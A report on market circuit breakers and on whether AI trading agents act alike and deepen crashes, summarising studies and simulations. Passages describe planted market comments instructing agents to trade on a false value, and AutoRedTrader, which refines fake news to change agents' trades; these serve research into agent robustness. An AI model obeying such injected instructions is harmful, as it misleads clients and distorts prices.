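The effects are larger early in the day because a halt then would leave the shares unsaleable for longer. The extra volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes than without a circuit breaker. The breaker does prevent some very large swings. Days when the highest and lowest prices differ by more than 6.5 per cent become rarer, but days with a difference of 4.5 to 6.5 per cent become more common.

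Past prices are therefore a poor guide for regulators choosing a new threshold. If a market fell by 5 per cent on one day in a hundred before it had a circuit breaker, a 5 per cent threshold will probably halt trading more often than one day in a hundred. Estimates based on past prices understate the frequency of halts most when the threshold is tight.

The model leaves out the problems that halts are meant to solve, such as uncertain execution and doubts about payment, so it measures their harm more than their benefit. In the published version, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to bet on mistaken beliefs. The length of the closure also matters. In a variant where the price can fall only so far while the market is shut, optimists can keep some of their borrowing. If they own 90 per cent of the wealth, the breaker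 raises prices and reduces volatility, but the original result still holds if they own 30 or 60 per cent.

That variant may be closer to the US rules for smaller falls. Price risk grows with the square root of time, so the risk over a 15-minute halt is only about a fifth of the risk over a full 390-minute trading day. A brief pause should therefore frighten borrowers much less than a closure until the evening.

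In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, investors sell early because they fear that everyone may need cash later, not because of a possible halt. A halt can prevent these pointless sales, but a regulator cannot easily tell these investors from those who need cash now, so the best rule depends on which group is probably selling.

### China's four days

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent.

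On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index took more than two hours of trading to reach the first threshold. After the pause, it reached the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it passed both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

This is the most striking evidence for the magnet effect, and it fits the theory well. The thresholds were tight for such a volatile market, and the second was only two percentage points below the first. Investors who still held shares after the first halt could expect to be unable to sell for the rest of the day if the market fell slightly further.

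But two days in one week cannot show how far the index would have fallen without the rule. Investors also expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week, which gave them another reason to sell early. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for China's daily price limits on individual shares. It also cites a study of the Tehran exchange that did find a magnet effect, mainly among institutional investors. Limits on individual shares may not have the same effect as a market-wide closure, because they leave investors free to sell other shares.

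### March 2020

The US thresholds of 2013 were not reached until March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

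The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts had also calmed the market. The SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with, and volatility usually falls during the morning even without a halt.

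The working group saw no magnet effect either. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt, that it fell 12.2 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13, and that it fell 6.1 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7. This is weak evidence. The magnet effect concerns the speed of selling just before a threshold, so a further fall after the halt has little relevance. The two near misses show only that any magnet effect was not always strong enough to pull the index to the threshold. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee had cited China's experience in recommending a return to a 10 per cent threshold. The near misses were still enough to persuade its one member who later joined the working group that this was no longer needed.

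Studies of trading records have found mixed effects. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders traded less aggressively just before the four halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that shares became more volatile and more expensive to trade immediately after reopening. But trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, as Greenwald and Stein's theory predicts. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped on balance.

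Chen and colleagues looked at a longer period, measuring how far S&P 500 futures were from the nearest threshold at each moment between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey's summary of the results, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a halt, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. Further sharp falls also became more likely. This matches their model, but a market gets closer to the threshold by falling, and volatility tends to rise in falling markets anyway.

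These findings are compatible if a looming halt makes traders more nervous overall while some of them wait for the pause. The WFE, the exchanges' own trade body, bases its result on four events, three of them just after the market opened. Chen and colleagues have far more data, but most of it comes from days when a halt was unlikely. Neither study can establish how much of the selling in March 2020 happened because traders expected a halt.

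### Pauses in single shares

Pauses in single shares happen often enough to allow better comparisons. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq's order records to compare changes around the pauses introduced after the Flash Crash with changes where no pause occurred. Pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Having the rule also changed how people traded when a pause was likely. So a pause can improve the price without calming the market, and a study that measures only volatility would miss this benefit.

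The bands were tested most severely on 24 August 2015, when a fall in Chinese shares led to a very low opening in New York. Trading in individual securities paused roughly 1,300 times, often repeatedly in the same one. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on arbitrageurs who compare a fund with the shares it owns. Arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth when some of those shares were paused or not yet open, and they could not trade the fund while it was paused. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* reports a view from that week that the pauses had done little to stop the fall as buyers disappeared.

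Exchanges then changed how paused securities reopen. If the reopening auction would produce a price too far from the last one, it now runs longer and accepts a wider range of prices. When trading resumed after the market-wide halts of March 2020, funds listed on exchanges with this procedure were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds listed on Nasdaq, which had not yet adopted it for such halts. The comparison is rough because the exchanges list different funds, but it suggests the way trading reopens can matter as much as the halt.

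Halts may not help when prices move because of real news, since a pause does not remove the reason for the move. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studies brief automatic halts in S&P 500 futures right after economic data releases. The halts delayed the move to a new price, and the price then tended to overshoot the level the data justified.

### How wide should the threshold be?

How tight a threshold is depends on how much prices normally move. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7 per cent a day, so a 7 per cent fall was ten times the usual move. In the first week of March the average was 3.3 per cent, so the same fall was only about twice the usual move. A fixed threshold therefore becomes tighter just when a magnet effect would be most harmful. Hui Chen told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds, and that regulators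 should look for signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in simulations of AI agents, where a wider threshold causes fewer false alarms but gives less protection.

Wide thresholds can also miss a fast crash. In 2010 the US market collapsed and recovered without reaching one. Price bands on individual shares reduce this problem because they respond to how fast a price moves. The distance between thresholds also matters. After a first halt, the US market must now fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one. The gap was two points in China and less than three in the US in 1997.

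### Halting linked markets together

The Brady Commission said that trading in shares, futures and options must stop together, because stopping or restricting trade in one market can remove the buyers from another, as it did on 20 October 1987.

Coordination between the share and futures markets had improved by 2020 but was still incomplete. Overnight, S&P 500 futures could not trade more than 5 per cent below their last close. They hit that limit before the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, so investors could not use them to gauge how far shares were likely to fall. Some turned to a large exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the fund's price moved by up to 10 per cent before the opening. During the day, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted futures by hand about a minute after share trading stopped, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

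In October 2020 the exchange widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent to match the threshold for shares. It also began to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so investors would have a current price to guide them in the auctions. This deliberate exception to halting everything together addresses the problem of uncertain prices that Greenwald and Stein described. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver still calls for common rules for the hours before the opening.

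### What happens to the sales that are waiting?

Portfolio insurers sell according to a formula based on price, so a 15-minute halt does not change how much they must sell. In the loop formula, a halt leaves the multiplier and the insured holdings unchanged. It can weaken the loop only by making demand more elastic or by leading investors to attribute less of the fall to bad news.

In the earlier example, an elasticity of 0.1 gave a loop gain of 0.68, which multiplied an initial fall by 3.1. If a pause brought in enough buyers to double the elasticity, the gain would drop to 0.34 and the multiplier to 1.5. But if fear of a halt drove away a fifth of the buyers beforehand, the gain would rise to 0.85 and the multiplier to almost 7. When the loop is already strong, losing a few buyers changes the size of the fall more than gaining the same number would.

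Today's thresholds, applied to the Dow on 19 October 1987, would have paused trading at 2,089 and 1,955 and closed the market at 1,797, not far above its actual close. The two 15-minute pauses would have given New York's clerks time to catch up with their orders and arbitrageurs time to find out what prices they were getting. They would hardly have been long enough for a pension fund to sell bonds and buy shares, or for a company's board to approve a share buyback, and the specialists alone could not have absorbed the portfolio insurers' backlog of sell orders.

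A longer halt gives buyers more time to act, but in Chen and colleagues' model it also gives investors more reason to sell before the halt begins. The closest thing to a test in 1987 came on Tuesday 20 October, when the futures market closed for 45 minutes. Share prices rose during the closure, fell again once futures reopened, and began a lasting recovery only after companies announced share buybacks.

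## Do AI agents form the same views, and what does that do to prices?

Portfolio insurers sold together in 1987 because their formulas responded to the same price falls. AI agents that trade on their own judgement don't share a formula, but they may still buy and sell together if they draw the same conclusions from the same news. Researchers have looked for this similarity in exam answers, trading games and simulated markets, and their results seem to conflict. Models make many of the same mistakes, yet in a trading game they followed the crowd less than professional traders did.

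### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

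| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (average pair) | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of HuggingFace's have nine. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

Unrelated models can easily agree more often than chance, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question's three wrong options attract 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the wrong answers, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will agree 54 per cent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). So the 60 per cent does not prove that the models inherited a common flaw. The cause of the agreement matters less to a market than the result, because traders who make the same mistake place the same orders.

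More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added 7 points, and sharing an architecture added 8. So the most important factor depends on the models and questions.

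Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here means how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree. For example, two unrelated models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly will both be right 64 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer another 1.3 per cent of the time, so their chance agreement is 65.3 per cent. If the real models agree on 80 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

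Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a trading firm would normally use. When one model graded another's answers, it also gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A firm that uses a second model to check its trading agent may therefore miss errors that both make.

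### AI traders that ignored the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for a study published in 2009. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. In the game, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and decides whether to buy, sell or stay out.

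In the game's fast-price version, the dealer who sets the price knows that every trader has real information and adjusts the price fully after each trade, so it always pays to follow one's own signal. In the slow-price version, the dealer thinks that most trades probably mean nothing and adjusts the price too little. The share is therefore still cheap after a run of purchases, and it can pay to buy even with a bad signal. The table uses the more detailed results in the revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026).

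| Share of decisions | Professionals, fast price | AI, fast price | Professionals, slow price | AI, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Buy or sell whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against either signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

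Economists call it an information cascade when traders ignore their own signals. It counts as herding only if they follow the majority, which the models never did. In the 9 per cent of decisions where they traded regardless of their signal, they always went against the crowd. But the professionals rarely herded either, doing so in only 5 or 6 per cent of decisions by Hansen and Lee's estimate. The AI figures are also averages, and individual models differed widely. In the fast-price game, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37 per cent.

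The models' written explanations suggest that most of them overlooked what the earlier trades revealed, rather than considering it and choosing to go against the crowd, though the explanations may not reflect how the models decided. They valued the share at 70 with a good signal (a 70 per cent chance of 100) and at 30 with a bad one. After four sales in a row, one agent with a bad signal decided to buy at 15.52 because its valuation of 30 was higher. In the slow-price game, the price stayed close to 50, between the two valuations, so valuing the share this way led the models to follow their signals almost every time.

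This shortcut reduced the models' profits. Once Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would pay, the models herded in 47 per cent of slow-price decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency. Firms will want agents that make the larger profit, although nobody in a real market can tell the agents so exactly when to herd.

### Agreeing without copying

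The exam results and the trading game are compatible, because agents can agree without copying one another. The game gave each trader a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals often disagreed. Suppose 100 agents are trading a share that is worth more than its price. If each has a separate signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, about 70 will buy and 30 will sell, and the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all rely on one equally accurate report, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 will sell, even though none is copying another.

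The single report is probably closer to how AI agents would trade. In a conference discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI model, since almost everything available to it is public. Liu also pointed out that the human results are from before 2009, and that developers may have trained the models not to herd.

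In one variation of the game, Hansen and Lee made red signals mean good news and green signals mean bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All the agents in each run used the same model, so a market of Claude 3.5 agents made the same error without any of them following the crowd. Asking agents to play a professional trader, an automated adviser or an ordinary person hardly changed their decisions, which suggests that firms cannot get varied views just by assigning different roles.

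Shared views also make it harder for others to learn from trades. In Wang (2026), *AI in Information Cascades*, some financial analysts rely on the same AI signal and others on their own evidence. The shared signal makes runs of identical recommendations more likely. Observers who know this will treat a run as weaker evidence, because ten recommendations may be one opinion repeated. But they can do this only if they know roughly how many analysts use the AI. In Jacklin and colleagues' theory of the 1987 crash, prices rose too high because traders underestimated how many purchases were automatic.

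### Are stronger models more alike when they trade?

Ross and colleagues measured similarity in trading decisions instead of exam answers. They compared what remains of each order without the part that corrects a mispricing:

remainder = order − λ × (true value − price).

Each model has its own estimated λ, the number of shares it buys per dollar of underpricing. If λ is 0.5 and a share worth $120 costs $100, the underpricing accounts for 10 shares, so a model that buys 13 has a remainder of 3. A remainder can be a sensible response to other information, such as a rising price. But if many agents have positive remainders at the same time, they push the price up by more than the mispricing justifies.

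The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the corrective part and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs with higher average scores on two general tests: MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference.

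A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even a million such agents would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The evidence that similarity rises with capability is much weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. Ross and colleagues mention no correction for this, and their significance tests are probably too favourable. Most of the models are small and cheap, and the two capability tests rank some of them differently. The paper's appendix lists eight models instead of seven, and among them GPT-5.4-nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score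 but the third-highest Chatbot Arena score.

The finding about providers is even weaker. The eight models include two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to rule out the effect of a shared developer that Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models. Ross and colleagues still conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

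A higher correlation may also mean only that better models answer less erratically. Suppose the part of the remainder that all models share has a variance of 0.010, and the random part falls from 0.020 to 0.005 as models improve. The correlation doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, but a large group's average order varies no more than before, because the random parts cancel out in the average. Ross and colleagues recognise that capability could affect both the correlation and the total variance, but they report a single floor for the whole panel, so we do not know whether stronger models raise it.

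### A simulated market with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then let models trade a single share for 100 rounds. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the rounds and drops to $90 after two-thirds. Each agent receives an estimate of that value. Each market contains copies of one model and "noise traders" that buy and sell at random. The main result is the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

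The error fell as AI agents replaced noise traders. The table shows the error for each of three models when every trader was an AI agent.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of underpricing | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet scores highest on the general tests, but it left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. When the agents had good information, the size of their corrections mattered more than their general ability, and their similarity did no harm on average.

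The error five to seven times that of a market of noise traders alone came from a second experiment, in which every agent also read eight market comments each round. In some runs these were ordinary remarks that pointed in different directions, and every order the agents placed still moved the price towards the true value. In the other runs, all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believes this values a share truly worth $120 at about $92 to $96, so it sells at $100 when it should buy. In these runs, when all the traders were AI agents, the proportion of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

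The experiment shows that AI agents can seriously distort prices when they all believe the same false story. It provides less evidence about how much their similarity matters, because no run compared copies of one model with a mixed group. A varied group of people who read only those eight comments might have distorted prices just as much. The comments also included an instruction, so the experiment partly tests whether agents follow instructions.

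The market also had no well-informed outsiders. A real share trading a fifth below its value would attract buyers who had not read the comments or did not believe them. The experiment used one asset and three runs for each setting, so the figure of five to seven times is an illustration of what can happen, not a forecast.

Fake news had a smaller effect in a less one-sided test. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes AutoRedTrader, a system that writes fake financial news and refines it according to how an agent reacts. About 69 per cent of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27 per cent changed the trade. A fake item could still move prices if it changed many agents' trades.

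### Would a mixture of models help?

The appendix to Ross and colleagues' paper divides the remainder into three parts: one shared by agents built on the same family of models, one that all agents share because of their circumstances, and one that is random. If these have variances of 3, 3 and 4, two agents that use the same family have a correlation of 0.6, and two that use different families have a correlation of 0.3. A large population that uses one family counts as 1.7 independent agents, and one spread evenly over very many families counts as 3.3.

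Mixing models therefore makes agents act less alike, but it doesn't remove the similarity that comes from shared circumstances. In the simulation, this similarity came mainly from identical starting portfolios, which made the agents run out of cash or shares at about the same time. False news that every agent reads is another shared circumstance, so mixing models would give little protection if all of them believed it.

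Similar prompts can also make agents act alike. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) simulates a stock market populated by AI agents. According to Ren and colleagues, agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways that could affect the market's stability. Firms that buy a ready-made trading agent from the same supplier might trade alike even if each can choose its own underlying model.

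### Why simulated markets disagree

Some simulations with AI traders produce sensible prices and others produce bubbles. Much seems to depend on what the agents know. Hansen and Lee describe an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which agents knew the expected dividends and interest rates, which is enough to calculate what the asset is worth. Prices stayed close to that value. Ren and colleagues describe TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread among them and produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

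How information is presented also matters. Ren and colleagues contrast Hansen and Lee's results with *Fin-Bias*, which found that models largely copy whatever analyst's rating appears in a report, even if the rating is fake. A model can therefore ignore other traders' purchases, which it sees as a list of trades, and still defer to an opinion in a document. This deference is more worrying if many agents receive the same documents.

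Agents may also turn their views into orders more directly than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds a much closer link between AI agents' stated expectations and their trades than earlier research found among human investors. People often change their minds about a share without trading it, and this inertia spreads out their orders. If AI agents lack this inertia, they will place larger orders, and place them sooner, when a shared view changes. The paper also finds that trading volume rises with disagreement among the agents, so agents whose views converge would find fewer other agents to trade with.

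### Is there evidence from real accounts?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI agents herd in a live market, although standard methods exist. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure compares the share of a group buying a stock with the share expected by chance. Researchers could also calculate the correlation between agents' positions. Ren and colleagues found no study that had used either method on AI agents trading live.

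Public trading tests give some hints about whether AI models behave alike. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Most lost money over a short season, but that doesn't show they made the same trades. LiveTradeBench found that each model had a distinct and stable style, which is evidence that they don't all trade alike. It is weaker evidence about how they would trade in a crisis, when such differences can disappear.

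Even copies of one model do not always make the same decision. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which leading models, given identical inputs, repeated their decisions between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. This randomness makes any two agents less alike, but it largely cancels out across thousands of agents, so their combined behaviour still reflects the tendency they share.

Chatbots also seem to affect trading in real markets already. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect their trades and market outcomes. Ren and colleagues cite *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, which found that a language model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's share returns, but that the predictions became less useful as more people used such models. We would expect this decline if many traders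 acted on the same correct reading and moved prices sooner. But other traders could have learned to exploit the same headlines without AI, so the decline only suggests that AI use was the cause.

Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, argues that individual investors who use the same chatbots will make the same mistakes, and that professionals will profit by trading against them. Their trades would limit the mispricing, as long as the professionals had enough money and did not rely on the same models. The paper has no data on how chatbot users trade.

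The most important similarity between agents may appear only when markets are under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models agents that respond to one another as well as to events. In their model, if agents defer more to their peers under stress, they begin to act together even without a shared shock. The model's numbers are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting it to real market data for later work.

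## What happens when AI agents share a selling rule, and what stops them?

By September 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents could trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena, cites this figure and simulates how such agents would affect a falling market. If every account held $30,000 of shares, as in the simulation, the agents would control about $4.5 billion. Portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion in 1987, when the market was much smaller. Agents on this scale could not repeat the 1987 crash, but they could move the price of a thinly traded stock.

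Other figures for the use of AI in finance are larger and vaguer. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent used them to help manage a portfolio. Seers (2026) reports a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms already used AI agents, but most of this use is not trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech given as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

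A pension fund in 1987 had to buy its selling formula, but an AI agent may have one that nobody chose, because the language model behind it tends to sell after prices fall. Every account that runs on the same model then shares that tendency.

### Which models sell when prices fall?

Wang and Saxena tested the models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Each description gave the price of one of three large US stocks, the price change over the last five minutes, and the account's position of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3 per cent loss. The model had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions also included a headline with bad news.

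The models behaved very differently when they were given only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if the position was already losing money, and did so in 89 per cent of cases when the price had dropped by 6 per cent. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sold in up to a third of cases if they were at a loss.

DeepSeek's behaviour is close to an informal stop-loss rule, although it was only asked for an order. The evidence is thin, with only nine answers per situation (three stocks, three repetitions each), so 89 per cent means eight out of nine.

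### A crash with 400 agents

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. Ordinary investors who know its value buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when prices have been volatile. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as an open-source design called TradingAgents took to decide in the researchers' tests. In these runs, the agents buy and sell with the probabilities measured in the tests instead of calling a live model, and they always sell everything in one order.

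An outside seller then starts a fall. The table shows the average lowest point over 50 runs.

| 400 agents following | Outsider sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | Outsider sells 220,000 shares in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | −2.6% | −9.2% |
| Luna | −2.6% | −9.2% |
| Gemini | −4.6% | −10.8% |
| DeepSeek | −6.7% | −17.3% |

The larger sale on its own produces a fall about as deep as the Flash Crash of 2010. DeepSeek agents almost double that fall, while Luna agents add nothing because they ignore prices. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the larger sale lowers the price by 23.7 per cent, and even the smaller one lowers it by at least 10 per cent in nearly every run. In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sell two-thirds of their clients' shares at least 5 per cent below their value, and the clients end 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had kept their shares. In separate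 runs, a false headline crashes the market whichever of the three models the agents use.

When the agents decide every minute instead of every four, the 9.2 per cent fall deepens to 35.9 per cent. A rough calculation explains why. Because ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount, the price settles where their purchases match the sales:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

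The outsider sells 733 shares a second, which gives a price fall of $9.17. If 400 agents also sell their 120,000 shares within one four-minute cycle, they add 500 shares a second and the fall grows to $15.40. If they sell within one minute, they add 2,000 shares a second and the fall grows to $34.20. Both calculated falls are slightly smaller than the simulated ones, but they show that the price drops much further when agents sell the same shares faster than buyers arrive.

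The results also depend heavily on the buyers. In the simulation, they know exactly what the share is worth, never run out of money and never become nervous, so the price always recovers. Buyers in October 1987 had none of these advantages. Doubling the number of simulated buyers halves the outsider's fall to 4.6 per cent, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepen it to 8.6 per cent.

The number 400 applies only to this market, where $12 million of sales over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. Wang and Saxena compare this market to a thinly traded stock. When they randomly redrew the nine answers per situation, the 17.3 per cent fall mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. Redrawing does not test whether DeepSeek would answer the same way in a real crash or with a different prompt. They also ran a live check in which a model made each decision, but it used only Luna and a false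 headline. It therefore did not test the selling on falling prices that makes DeepSeek agents dangerous.

### Which safeguards work?

The next table shows what happens to the same two sales when one feature of the market with 400 DeepSeek agents changes.

| Change | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.7% | −17.3% |
| Five investor personalities instead of one prompt | −7.9% | −14.1% |
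| Agents decide at different intervals | −5.4% | −13.3% |
| Exchange price bands | −6.7% | −12.9% |
| Equal mixture of the three models | −4.9% | −12.8% |
| Loss limit that stops an agent from trading | −3.3% | −9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | −2.6% | −9.2% |

The price bands follow the limit up-limit down rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. They pause trading twice in a typical run of the larger crash, but the agents' orders wait during each pause and then go through. In the smaller crash the bands make no difference, probably because the price falls slowly enough for the bands to move down with it.

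The freeze stops all the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute variation within a minute, which is roughly 0.2 per cent at the simulation's level of noise. It acts without waiting for a language model to respond, and it removes the agents' effect completely. The exchange's bands allow 5 per cent, so much of the freeze's advantage over them may come from its tighter threshold.

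A threshold that tight also causes false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stops DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's own purchases move the price. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation cuts these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. An exchange could hardly close a whole market this often, but stopping only the AI agents disrupts trading much less. The freeze works in the simulation because the ordinary investors can keep buying. If AI agents did much of the buying in a real market, a freeze would remove buyers along with sellers, as the automatic pauses at trading firms did in 2010.

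The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position. It works because DeepSeek sells mainly when its position is down about 3 per cent, so the limit switches the agent off just as it becomes likely to sell. A client who wanted protection from losses would find this limit odd, because it leaves the shares in the account while the price falls.

In this simulation, such clients are better off holding, even after real bad news. If the share's value drops by 8 per cent, 400 agents without safeguards push the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. With both the freeze and the loss limit, the price ends within 0.1 per cent of the new value. A real client cannot count on the price recovering within the hour, and prices did not recover that quickly in October 1987.

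A stop-loss order, the familiar kind of loss limit, sells the position instead. Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss order at 3 per cent, and as a result 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. The first sales triggered other agents' orders, and those sales triggered more. If all 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares at almost the same moment, the price drops by $48 even at the normal price impact, before ordinary investors can buy much. The 50 exceptions are probably the runs with Luna agents and the smaller sale, where the price normally falls by only 2.6 per cent, too little to trigger the orders.

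Stop-loss orders are also the safeguard that most resembles portfolio insurance. Adding the freeze does not help, since the orders bypass it. Even with it, the price collapsed in all 150 runs of the larger crash. Real investors' stop-loss orders would probably do less damage, because the investors bought at different prices and their thresholds would be more scattered.

Mixing the three models helps because it replaces some agents with others that sell less. In the larger crash, the mixture gives a fall of 12.8 per cent, compared with an average of 12.4 per cent when the models are run separately, so variety itself seems to add no benefit. Replacing every DeepSeek agent with a Luna agent would make the market less varied than the mixture but safer in this respect.

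Different timing helps because it spreads the orders out. Giving each agent its own interval of between one and ten minutes also raised the average interval from four minutes to five and a half, so some of the improvement comes from slower trading rather than variety. Splitting each sale into smaller orders works in the same way. Using two orders reduces the fall from 17.3 per cent to 13.2 per cent, and using four reduces it to 11.2 per cent.

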